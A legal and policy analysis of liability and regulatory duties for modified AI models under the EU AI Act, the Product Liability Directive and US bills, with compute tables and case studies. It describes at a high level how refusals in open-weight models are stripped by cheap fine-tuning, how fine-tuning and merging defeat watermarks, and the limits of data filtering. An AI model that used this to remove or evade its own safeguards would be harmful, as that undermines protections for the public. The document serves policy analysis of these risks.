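In May 2026, the Financial Times reported that it had used software to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware (republished in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, 2026). Other people have used similar software to make thousands of altered models.

Changes like this use far too little computing to cross any legal threshold, and even a much heavier attack stays below every threshold. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open models with 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens of biology text, which takes about 6 × 6.9 × 10^9 × 3.05 × 10^8 ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP.

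| Threshold | Training compute | Multiple of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| EU one-third rule, for this model | 7.6 × 10^21 FLOP | 600 |
| EU fallback for ordinary models of unknown compute | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 2,600 |
| SB 1047, for a new covered model | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.4 million |
| Frontier model in US state laws | 10^26 FLOP | 7.9 million |

Lower thresholds wouldn't fix this. The start-up in an earlier example, which fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on customer-service conversations, used 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, over three times as much as the biology attack. Any compute threshold low enough to cover the attack would also cover the start-up.

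The attacker in OpenAI's test is a partial exception. At Jack Clark's early-2024 price, $1 million buys about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to exceed the EU fallback, but any seven-figure budget is below SB 1047's $10 million threshold.

A law that uses compute to decide who takes over responsibility for a model will therefore leave responsibility for the most dangerous changes that take little compute with the original developer or with nobody. In practice, the main opportunity to deal with these changes is the original developer's work before release. SB 1047's duty of reasonable care would have required that work, and the Code of Practice asks for it from signatories whose models have systemic risk.

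### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

Refusals are easy to remove, perhaps because safety training leaves the model's underlying abilities in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, cites an argument that such training often acts as a "wrapper" around what the model can already do.

Researchers have developed methods meant to make safety training harder to undo. Casper and colleagues find that the developers of these methods often report resistance to thousands of hostile fine-tuning examples, but that the best methods withstand only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

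O'Brien and colleagues tried to stop models from learning dangerous material in the first place. They trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with and some without text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter searched every document for listed terms. The stricter version removed any document containing at least two, which took out about 8% of the collection used for the main training run. In the other version, a small AI model checked some of the flagged documents and restored those that looked harmless.

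O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with a public set of questions on biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. On the version with the answers that were hardest to guess, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly undid those earlier safeguards, but it did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked.

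The protection has clear limits:

- The heaviest attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so computing isn't much of an obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data may be, and suggest that collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars. The wider collection that supplied their biology dataset and questions had cost over $200,000 to make.
- A filtered model could still answer dangerous questions when someone supplied a text containing the answer. Another safeguard blocked this, but no combination survived both fine-tuning and supplied texts.
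- Filtering seems to work for precise scientific knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as writing abuse or agreeing to harmful requests.
- The models were small, and the tests measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack.

The second limit may matter less than it seems, because a person who can find the right text needs the model less. It's still unclear whether filtering can help against hacking, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

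OpenAI's filtering was less successful. For gpt-oss, the company removed some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. But the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't reduced this way. Removing half the texts on a subject may leave enough to learn it from. Casper and colleagues add that developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to compare them precisely.

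A more recent study, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), examines filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. It argues that filtering is still safer than current safeguards added after pre-training, though it is hard to get right for knowledge with both good and bad uses. It suggests that a closed developer could give the public a filtered model and trusted users a full one. An open developer could similarly publish the filtered weights and keep the full model on its own servers, but would have to pay for at least part of the training twice.

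### What a developer can do before release, and what it can't do later

The gpt-oss test shows that a well-funded developer can remove its model's refusals, train the model for dangerous tasks, compare it with other models and let outsiders criticise the method. Large companies already treat part of this work as normal. A person close to Meta told the Financial Times that the company assesses its open models before release and withholds those with "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient safeguards. Google said its open models go through rigorous safety evaluations before launch.

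A developer can test a model in the weeks before release, but it has to filter the data before training. If it discovers afterwards that the filter failed, it may have to retrain the model from scratch. A regulator that wants developers to filter their data therefore has to make that clear long before anyone applies to release a model.

A test can't cover everything that happens to the model later. METR noted that OpenAI's test of gpt-oss did not cover the case where a biology start-up might retrain the model heavily for legitimate reasons and publish the result, which others might then build on. If the start-up used only 20% of the original compute, it would have no provider duties under the EU's one-third indicator.

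After release, the developer can't correct other people's copies or reliably trace derivative models. Casper and colleagues report that common changes, including fine-tuning and merging, can make current watermarks undetectable. Researchers can sometimes work out a model's ancestry from its weights, but doing so for all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and existing methods work poorly on merged and distilled models. A law could realistically require developers to check popular public derivatives, but not to find every derivative.

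It is fairest to judge a developer by whether it tested for the changes it could reasonably expect, using the methods and evidence available at release. Developers of open models would have to do more than test the unmodified model, but the extra work is justified because strangers will modify it. A closed developer that sells fine-tuning should also test for harmful changes, though it can screen its customers as well.

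### The cost for a smaller laboratory

OpenAI hasn't published what the gpt-oss test cost. Based on the available figures, the basic work seems cheap, but the full programme does not.

| Work | Known cost |
|---|---|
| The heaviest fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* | About 34 hours of processor time (17 hours on two processors) |
| Filtering the training data for those models | Less than 1% of training compute, or 1.5 days on 80 processors |
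| Making the wider collection that supplied the biology dataset and questions | Over $200,000, but other researchers can reuse it |
| A full attack like the one OpenAI imagined | A seven-figure computing budget |

A small laboratory can afford to remove its model's refusals and run public tests on the result. These tests would probably reveal much of the danger, since removing refusals and adding a browser produced most of the improvement in OpenAI's biology tests. On a model using 100 billion parameters per token, the fine-tuning attack would take roughly 500 hours of processor time, a small expense next to training such a model. Filtering the training data should also get cheaper relative to training as models grow, because its cost depends mainly on the amount of text, but a laboratory that starts from someone else's weights can't filter the original data.

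Expert judgement is harder to obtain. OpenAI used 19 scientists with doctorates to set the human baseline for one biology test and 12 for another. Even with its own advanced training software, it lacked the capacity to fine-tune every comparison model. A small laboratory could use published baselines and tests, but it might struggle to find reviewers cleared to handle dangerous material.

If a law required every developer of open models to repeat OpenAI's programme, only large companies could afford to publish them. A better rule would require the cheap tests from any developer whose model might be dangerous, and the expensive ones only if the cheap tests' results came close to a published limit. Regulators could reduce the cost further by maintaining shared tests and expert baselines, which would also let small laboratories compare their results with OpenAI's.

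## Who pays when a modified model causes harm

Developers owe their duties under frontier AI laws to the state, and most of those duties apply before anything has gone wrong. Civil liability requires developers to compensate people they have injured. SB 53 doesn't make developers pay for damage, and only the Attorney General could have enforced SB 1047's safety duties. People harmed by a modified model therefore have to rely on the general law of negligence and defective products.

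That law has no compute threshold, so even someone who removes a small model's refusals on a home computer could have to pay for an injury.

Suppose company A publishes the weights of a capable model under a permissive licence. B, a hobbyist, removes its refusals and republishes the model. C uses B's version to write malicious software that shuts down a hospital's computers. A patient dies because treatment comes too late, and the hospital spends $2 million on repairs. C is liable, but victims can rarely collect from an anonymous criminal, so they will want to know whether A or B also has to pay.

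### Duty and breach under American negligence law

Negligence in the United States is mostly state law, so the details vary by state. *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four things a claimant must establish: a duty to act as a reasonably prudent person would, a breach of that duty, a causal link between the breach and the harm, and an actual injury.

People generally owe reasonable care when their own conduct creates a risk of physical harm, but they usually have no duty to control strangers. The patient's family would argue that A owed reasonable care because publishing the weights was A's own conduct. A would respond that the family wants it to control B and C, but the family's argument seems better. The hospital's claim is weaker than the family's because many states limit negligence claims for purely financial loss.

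Whether A breached its duty depends on what it did before release. If A removed the refusals itself, tested the result and found little added danger, it has a good defence. If it only measured how often the unmodified model refused, its defence is much weaker.

Courts treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and security. A could point out that hardly any developers have reported tests like OpenAI's, so the industry has no such standard yet. That would help A but not settle the matter, because a whole industry can be careless. Courts also often treat violating a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The family might therefore cite a breach of SB 53, even though they can't sue under SB 53 itself.

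It would be easier to show that B was careless, because B removed the safeguards on purpose. B might have had a good reason, such as helping security researchers who need a model that will discuss malicious software. But B could have shared the model with only those researchers instead of publishing it.

### Causation and other people's crimes

The family must also show that the patient would have lived but for the defendant's carelessness. If C could have used another company's open model of similar ability, A will use the marginal-risk argument as a defence, claiming that its release made no difference. B can make the same argument more strongly, because C could have quickly removed the refusals from A's original model.

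A court might be reluctant to accept this, because if every careless publisher can point to the others, the victims can't recover from any of them. The law makes an exception when several causes operate at once and each would have been enough to cause the harm, but models that C never used didn't contribute to the attack. The family might fail before the court reaches this question, because it has to prove which model C used, and neither A nor B has logs from C's computer.

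Negligence law covers only foreseeable harm, but a defendant needn't have foreseen the exact sequence of events. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) illustrates this with a case in which a burning rat started a fire. It argues that if a type of model is known to behave erratically, the developer can't escape liability just because the particular accident was bizarre. In the hospital case, A could easily foresee that someone would remove the refusals. If A said it didn't know how good the model was at hacking, the court would ask what a reasonable developer would have found out, so failing to test the model would be a poor excuse.

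Courts have traditionally held that an independent crime can break the chain of causation. They make an exception when the defendant's conduct was careless because it risked such a crime. If A was careless because it published a model that would greatly help hackers, it can't easily claim that a hacker's crime was a surprise. A still has a better argument than B, because two other people's decisions came between its release and the attack.

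*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023) described a similar case, in which a terrorist uses a modified model to start a pandemic. It predicted that the unknown person who tuned and released the modified version would be liable, and that the original developer probably would not be, even under the draft EU AI Act, which it read as imposing liability for foreseeable harm. It considered this unreasonable once it was clear how easily people could make large models dangerous.

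No American court appears to have decided whether someone in A's or B's position is liable. Another Lawfare article, written while SB 1047 was pending, argues that courts can allow negligence claims against AI developers without waiting for legislation, so a court may answer the question before a legislature does.

Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, proposes making some of these claims easier to bring. Under this proposal, a jury could consider a claim without further evidence of carelessness if the model did something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly failed to perform as safely as people may expect. This would help most if a modified model attacked the hospital by itself, and less against A or B here, because the model did what C asked.

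### American product liability and the removed safety guard

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer may have to pay for injuries from a defective product even if it took every possible care. In practice, the rule is often less strict for design defects. Hyperdimensional, an AI policy newsletter, explains that the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement, an influential guide for judges, moved these defects to a test that weighs risks against usefulness, much as negligence law does. Complaints about a model's dangerous abilities would mostly concern its design.

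The institute's older restatement, from 1965, applies strict liability only if the product reaches the user without substantial change in its condition. New York's highest court took a similar approach in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), where a worker was injured after an employer cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine. The court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable for the design when someone else had deliberately bypassed a built-in safety feature. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a case about a meat grinder without its guard, the same court accepted that a manufacturer might still have to warn people about the danger of removing the guard.

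Refusals resemble those guards, so A would rely heavily on *Robinson*. The family could reply that a guard anyone can remove in minutes was never adequate. Some states also hold manufacturers responsible for alterations they could have foreseen, and A could have foreseen this one. A duty to warn would achieve little, because a warning doesn't deter someone who wants to cause harm.

It's also unclear whether free weights are a product. The 1998 restatement defines products mainly as tangible property and includes other things only if people distribute and use them in a similar enough way. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over a hosted chatbot to proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. That ruling doesn't settle whether downloadable weights are a product. *Product Liability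 Claims Against AI Developers*, by the law firm Leake Andersson, describes the future of such claims as uncertain.

Giving a model away wouldn't necessarily protect A. The 1998 restatement covers commercial distributors who give away products to promote another part of their business, and A might publish weights to attract customers to its hosted service. B has no business to promote, so the family would probably have to sue B for negligence.

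### The European Union's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), settles part of this question. Article 4(1) defines software as a product. The directive imposes liability without fault, so an injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

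The directive's original text covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed this to "after 8 December", so the directive now includes those placed on the market on the 9th. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, but the law firm Jones Day warns in *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* that a substantial modification or update after the deadline may bring one under the new rules.

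A court would probably treat a model as software, or at least as a component of the system that runs it. Recital 13 names AI systems as an example of software, and one reason it gives for covering software is that software can cause damage through its execution. A developer could still argue that weights aren't software, because they can't run without a separate program and the recital excludes information, including "the mere source code of software".

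The main dividing line is commercial activity, as the table shows.

| Situation | Who is liable if the model is defective | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| A volunteer publishes an open-source model outside any commercial activity | Nobody under the directive | Article 2(2) |
| A company builds the volunteer's model into its product | The company, but not the volunteer | Article 8(1), recital 15 |
| A company builds another company's commercially supplied model into its product | Both companies, if the model made the product defective | Articles 8(1) and 12(1) |
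| A business substantially modifies a model outside the original developer's control and supplies it commercially | The business, as manufacturer of the modified product | Article 8(2) |
| A hobbyist does the same without any commercial activity | Not the hobbyist | Articles 4(7) and 8(2) |

If both companies are liable, an injured person can claim the full amount from either of them.

A volunteer's model would be outside the directive even without the open-source exclusion, because placing a product on the market requires a commercial activity. The exact terms of the volunteer's licence therefore matter less under the directive than under the AI Act.

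Companies that publish models for free are harder cases. Under recital 14 of the European Union's directive, supplying software for a price is commercial, and usually so is supplying it in exchange for personal data. Uploading software to an open repository isn't commercial by itself. But recital 26 covers free products that a business supplies for commercial reasons, such as in a sponsorship campaign. A company that gives away weights to promote its paid hosted version would probably be covered, though neither recital addresses that case directly.

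### When does a fine-tuning developer become the manufacturer?

Under Article 4(18), a modification is substantial if product safety rules treat it as such. If those rules set no threshold, the modification must both change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee, and create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk. The test doesn't refer to compute, so a modification that takes little compute can be substantial. *Produkthaftung und KI*, published by Computer Weekly, suggests that training an AI on a company's own data could qualify.

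The condition about foresight could make it harder for a careful developer than for a careless one to show that someone else has become the manufacturer. An original developer that tests what happens when people remove its model's refusals has foreseen that change, so the change may no longer count as substantial.

Permissive licences raise a similar problem. Under Article 4(5), a modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it. The MIT licence permits every modification in advance. Read literally, Article 4(5) would therefore put strangers' changes within the control of any commercial developer that uses the licence. Article 8(2) would then not apply to the fine-tuning developer, and Article 11(2) would stop the original developer from arguing that the defect arose after release.

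A court might not adopt that reading. Recital 18 states that a manufacturer doesn't consent to the addition of a component merely by making it technically possible or by not prohibiting it. Recital 50 gives the example of a television maker that presents another company's video app as part of the television. Giving everyone general permission to make changes goes further than not prohibiting them, but it is much less specific than endorsing one app. No court has yet interpreted the clause for an AI model.

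The fine-tuning developer might be liable in any case. Under Article 4(10), anyone who develops a product, or markets it under their own name, is its manufacturer. Suppose a start-up fine-tunes A's model to give medical advice, sells it under its own brand, and the model recommends a dangerous dose. The start-up would find it hard to deny being the manufacturer of the medical product.

Someone who is liable only as a modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product the modification didn't affect. That defence suits a machine with separate parts, but fine-tuning can shift weights throughout a model, so the fine-tuning developer would probably have to show that the original model gave the same dangerous answer. If the original weights are downloadable, it can run that comparison itself. The original developer may also be liable if the defect was already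 there when it released the model commercially.

The directive is much less useful to the victims of the hospital attack. Only natural persons can claim, and only for injury, certain property damage and the loss of non-professional data, so the hospital couldn't recover its $2 million. The patient's family would have to show that the model was defective. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, but recital 46 links this to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", which hardly describes a criminal's use. Under Article 13, a manufacturer can't reduce its liability by showing that a third party contributed to the harm, but this only helps claimants who have already shown that the product was defective.

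Liability has an end date, which is one advantage for developers over the AI Act. Claims generally expire ten years after the product was placed on the market, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A substantially modified product gets a new ten-year period.

### National laws and the missing AI Liability Directive

EU directives need national laws to take effect between private parties, and many states are behind schedule. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) reports that only Hungary and Croatia had finished their laws about two months before the deadline of 9 December 2026. Another 12 states had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany then published its act on 27 October. In states that miss the deadline, courts will mostly have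 to keep applying the old national rules.

The German government's bill kept both the exclusion for non-commercial open-source software and the modifier's liability, according to the Bundestag's *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). A&O Shearman finds that parliament changed only one provision, which now allows courts to order third parties to disclose evidence. An original developer might therefore have to hand over documents in a lawsuit against someone who fine-tuned its model, even if it has not been sued itself, but it can refuse to reveal trade secrets.

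National versions of the directive also differ, despite its aim of uniform rules. Courts can presume a defect if a claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving it, but Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive", according to Eversheds Sutherland. This could help people injured by derivative models, whose faults are often hard to trace. The United Kingdom isn't bound by the directive, but its Law Commission proposed in October 2026 treating software and AI systems as products too, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

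The European Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025 to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament split over such rules in October 2026. Socialist and Green members wanted AI companies to be liable like other manufacturers, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted a new act to cover testing and development as well. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Yet the AI Act gives injured people no right to compensation, so it can't replace liability rules. A new law would also have to decide how to divide responsibility for derivative models among the companies involved, a difficulty that *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses with the Socialist member Brando Benifei.

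### The AI LEAD Act

US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025) in September. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General sue. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car, for which parents can already sue the manufacturer. The bill has no compute or revenue threshold and no exemption for open-source models. It also covers financial harm but doesn't list companies among those who can sue, so the patient's family could bring a claim but the hospital probably couldn't.

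According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, a deployer (a person who uses or operates an AI system) would be treated as the system's developer after substantially modifying it. This is unlikely to shift liability from A to B, because a change is substantial only if the developer neither authorised it nor could reasonably have anticipated it. A's permissive licence authorised B's change. Even if the licence had forbidden it, A could easily have anticipated that someone would remove the refusals.

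B might still be liable, because the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who "designs, codes, produces" or owns an AI system. But A would lose its main protection. The bill exempts an original developer from strict liability only for harm "solely caused by a substantial modification", so a change that isn't substantial gives A no exemption. The family would still have to show that A's model was defective and unreasonably dangerous when it was released, taking foreseeable misuse into account.

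In a design claim based on carelessness, the family would normally have to prove that A could have used a reasonable alternative design. It might suggest filtering the training data or keeping the weights private. If it suggested keeping the weights private, a court would have to decide whether a closed release is an alternative design or a different product. If it is an alternative design, liability could penalise open release itself.

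A company that deploys an open model could also be liable to the same extent as the original developer if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. An American clinic running a Chinese open model might therefore have to pay for a defect it didn't create. The clinic could then try to recover the money from the developer, but it may fail for the same reason the injured person couldn't collect from the developer.

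BillTrack50 still listed the AI LEAD Act in committee in June 2026. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

### What a licence can disclaim

The MIT licence, like most open-source licences, provides the material "as is" and disclaims all liability. A licence can bind only people who accept it. B and C may have accepted A's terms when they copied the model, but the patient never did, so A's disclaimer doesn't stop the patient's family from suing.

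Article 15 of the EU directive on defective products forbids any contract term that limits or excludes liability towards an injured person. Under recital 31, a developer also can't make a defective product safe by warning of its possible side effects. The AI LEAD Act would similarly make contract terms unenforceable if they waived rights or unreasonably limited liability.

A disclaimer can still affect how businesses share the cost. Williams and colleagues note that a contract between an original developer and a fine-tuning developer can influence which of them bears the liability risk. If the medical start-up pays a patient and then tries to recover the money from A, A can rely on the licence as far as national law allows. The directive expressly lets a company that builds software into its product waive its right to recover compensation from a micro or small software maker. The injured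 person can still sue either company.

A licence that forbids removing safeguards could help a model's original developer more than a general disclaimer would. In Europe, it would support the original developer's argument that another developer's change was outside its control. In an American negligence case, it would be some evidence of care, though not much if the original developer knew that people would ignore it.

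### Should free releases be exempt?

A volunteer who gives a model away has no revenue to pay for insurance or lawyers. Even a lawsuit that fails could be ruinous, so the safest choice is not to publish. *Regulating Machine Learning Open-Source Software* makes a related argument about a non-profit that builds an image generator, and favors regulating deployment, which would shift liability from developers to users. The EU similarly says its exclusion is meant to avoid hampering research and innovation.

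The law professor Bryan Choi argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that openness shouldn't change the liability rule. He traces the idea of an open-source exception to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits. Tort law doesn't normally excuse people for causing harm because they were being generous, and the patient's family has lost just as much whether A sold the model or gave it away.

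Choi's argument is strongest for companies such as Meta, which can afford insurance and may profit indirectly from free releases. The argument that liability deters releases is strongest when unpaid individuals face strict liability, because they can be held liable however careful they were. Under negligence law, a volunteer who took reasonable care shouldn't have to pay damages, though proving that care costs money. Neither side has measured how often the fear of lawsuits prevents a release.

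The EU's dividing line fits these differences fairly well. It exempts volunteers from no-fault liability, but they can still be sued for negligence under national law. If a company builds a volunteer's model into a product, an injured customer can claim from the company, which has revenue and can buy insurance.

Victims of a volunteer like B have no intermediate business to sue. They can sue B for negligence, but a hobbyist with no money can't pay a judgment. Removing the exemption wouldn't help them much either. Article 8(5) of the directive allows but doesn't require member states to use compensation schemes, preferably not publicly funded, for victims who can't recover from anyone liable. A scheme funded by the companies that profit from AI could pay such victims without making volunteers buy insurance.

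## Three derivative models under every rule

The laws and bills divide responsibility for a modified model differently, so the same model can bring a full set of safety duties in Europe and none in California. This section applies the rules to three cases: a commercial product made by training an open model much further, a very large open model whose refusals an individual has removed, and a small model trained on a closed model's answers. The first is real, and the other two are hypothetical. Some of the rules are not in force, so some of the outcomes are what would have happened or may happen.

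### Composer 2, built on Kimi K2.5

In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a programming editor, released the coding model Composer 2 without mentioning where it came from. After users spotted references to Kimi, Cursor confirmed that it had started from Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Moonshot also confirmed this and said that Cursor used the model under an authorised commercial partnership, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces.

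According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first trained Kimi K2.5 on a large collection of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks that imitate its customers' requests. The reinforcement learning updated all of the model's weights.

Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from Kimi K2.5 and the rest from Cursor. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports the quarter as a share of "pretraining", which would put Cursor's share of the total above three quarters, since Cursor also did the reinforcement learning. Nobody outside the company has verified the figure, and Cursor had a reason to stress its own contribution.

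Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters on each token. Converting Robinson's fraction into FLOP also requires assuming how many tokens Moonshot trained the model on. The table uses two values, 15 trillion (about what DeepSeek used for R1's base model) and 30 trillion.

| | If Kimi K2.5 had 15 trillion tokens | If it had 30 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Added by Cursor | 8.6 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
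| Composer 2 in total | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^25 |

The legal results don't depend much on the assumption about how many tokens Moonshot used. Composer 2 passes the EU's 10^25 threshold if the number is more than 13 trillion, and it would pass the American 10^26 threshold only if the number is more than 130 trillion.

Under the EU rule, a developer that fine-tunes a model becomes a provider when its training compute reaches a third of the original model's. Cursor used about three times the original compute, which is nine times that threshold. To fall below it, Cursor's share of the total compute would have to be under a quarter instead of three-quarters. If Cursor couldn't estimate Moonshot's compute, a much lower fallback threshold would apply, and Cursor would still be a provider.

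The partnership would make Moonshot the provider only if Cursor had trained Composer 2 on Moonshot's behalf, but Cursor trained it for itself and sells it under its own name. According to Moonshot's statement, Cursor accessed Kimi K2.5 through a platform run by another company, Fireworks. Fireworks isn't the provider either, because under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines the provider is whoever has the model developed and markets it.

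If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, it would therefore have the systemic-risk duties as well as the ordinary ones. Its notification to the Commission would have to state the training compute to two significant figures and explain any approximations. A fine-tuning developer in this position has to estimate the compute used to train the base model as well as the compute it used itself.

Cursor could try to avoid these obligations by arguing that Composer 2 specialises in code and so isn't a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission, a model above 10^23 FLOP may, in exceptional cases, not count as general-purpose if it lacks significant generality. But Composer 2 also answers questions and writes plans, and it started as a general model, so this argument looks weak. Cursor could also argue that Composer 2 doesn't match the most advanced models. But the Commission would look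 at benchmark results, and Cursor describes Composer 2 in its own report as "a frontier-level coding model".

None of the American frontier laws or bills covers Composer 2, because even the combined compute is well below 10^26 FLOP. Cursor's next model may be covered. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* announces that the company is training a significantly larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute. If the comparison is with a model about the size of Composer 2, the new one would use between 1.2 and 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP. That would put it over the American threshold, and whose compute counts would matter only if the two partners counted theirs separately.

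### A frontier model without its refusals

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model using 3 × 10^26 FLOP and publishes the weights under a permissive licence. An individual then removes the model's refusals using 10^19 FLOP, which would cost about $7 at Jack Clark's early-2024 price, and uploads the altered model for free.

SB 1047 would have made the company consider this kind of change before release, and the individual would have had no duties.

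Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the company must publish a framework and a transparency report for its own release. The individual may owe a basic transparency report on the altered version, depending on whose original training run counts, which is unsettled.

The FRONTIER Act has a similar counting clause, but it defines a frontier developer as an "entity", where SB 53 uses "person". The bill doesn't define "entity". Its licensing rules for outside assessors apply to each "person or entity", which suggests that the drafters didn't consider a person to be an entity. On that reading, an individual who removes a model's refusals would have no duties under the federal bill, while a two-person company that did the same might face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

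In the EU, the company has all the systemic-risk duties, and its assessment before release should cover how easily others can remove the refusals. The individual's change used about a thirty-millionth of the original compute, far below the one-third threshold. Even if regulators treated the loss of refusals as a significant change, the individual would probably not count as a provider, because a provider must supply the model "in the course of a commercial activity". The hosting site isn't responsible in place of the company or the individual, because the guidelines treat the developer who uploads a model as its provider.

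A business that sold access to the same altered model couldn't rely on the commercial-activity condition. It would have to rely on the one-third indicator, and the Commission could answer that the indicator isn't the whole test.

Civil claims against the individual and the company would resemble those in the earlier hospital example.

### A small model trained on a closed model's answers

Suppose a start-up trains a model with 8 billion parameters from scratch on 4 trillion tokens, the last of which are answers it bought from a closed frontier model through an API. It publishes the weights under the MIT licence. The training takes about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, which would cost roughly $130,000 at Clark's price.

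The student model isn't a copy of its teacher, so it would not have been a derivative under SB 1047. It is also about 500 times too small to be a frontier model under SB 53, the amended RAISE Act or the FRONTIER Act. The 2025 version of the RAISE Act covered distillation separately, but only starting at $5 million in computing costs.

An emergency order against the teacher model under the FRONTIER Act would nominally cover a student model trained afterwards, but it wouldn't bind an independent start-up.

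Only EU law imposes regulatory duties on the start-up. The start-up trained a new model with more than 10^23 FLOP, so it is probably a provider. If it publishes the model as part of its business and meets the open-source conditions, it needs only a copyright policy and a summary of its training data.

The start-up could avoid even these duties by fine-tuning an existing open model of the same size on the teacher's answers. If the original developer had used 15 trillion tokens and the start-up added 5 billion, fine-tuning would use 1/3,000 of the original compute. Only the student trained from scratch would have a new provider, even though both students might have learned the same things from the same teacher.

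The teacher's developer has no duties for either student. It can forbid distillation in its terms of service, but that gives only the developer, not the public, a contract claim against the start-up. In a lawsuit over harm, the start-up would be the obvious defendant. A claim that the teacher's developer should have prevented the distillation would be new and difficult to win.

### The outcomes side by side

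The table assumes that the original developers supply their models in the EU and the American states, and that the estimate for Composer 2 is roughly right.

| Model | Rule | Who has duties | Which duties | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | SB 1047, SB 53, RAISE Act, FRONTIER Act | Nobody | None | Little, at the estimated compute |
| Composer 2 | EU AI Act | Cursor; Moonshot for Kimi K2.5 | Cursor: papers on its changes, all systemic-risk duties. Moonshot: at least a copyright policy and data summary | Moonshot's compute; whether a coding model is general-purpose |
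| Composer 2 | Civil liability | Cursor, perhaps Moonshot | Compensation | Which company's training caused the fault |
| Altered frontier model | SB 1047 | Original developer | Testing, reasonable care, withholding an unreasonable risk | The drafting of the $10 million condition |
| Altered frontier model | SB 53, RAISE Act | Original developer for its own release; perhaps the individual | Framework and reports; basic report for the individual | Whose original training run counts |
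| Altered frontier model | FRONTIER Act | The same | Similar, with higher penalties | The same, and whether an individual is an "entity" |
| Altered frontier model | EU AI Act | Original developer | All systemic-risk duties for its own model | Whether removing refusals is a significant change |
| Altered frontier model | Civil liability | The individual, perhaps the original developer | Compensation | Causation and foreseeability |
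| Distilled model | SB 1047, SB 53, RAISE Act, FRONTIER Act | Nobody | None | Little, at this size |
| Distilled model | EU AI Act | The start-up | Copyright policy and data summary | Whether the release is commercial |
| Distilled model | Civil liability | The start-up | Compensation | Whether the teacher's developer owes anything |

Composer 2 came out too early for the EU's new rules on defective products, so the older national rules apply to it unless a later update is substantial enough to make it a new product.

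### Gaps and overlaps

Most of the "nobody" entries come from size thresholds and have little to do with fine-tuning. If Cursor had trained Composer 2 from scratch with the same compute, it would still have no duties under the American frontier laws. Whether that is a problem depends on how well training compute predicts ability. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own coding test, against 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for GPT-5.4 Thinking, both leading closed models at the time. A company's own test of ordinary programming is weak evidence about danger, but it shows that a model trained with well under 10^26 FLOP can perform close to leading models in one field.

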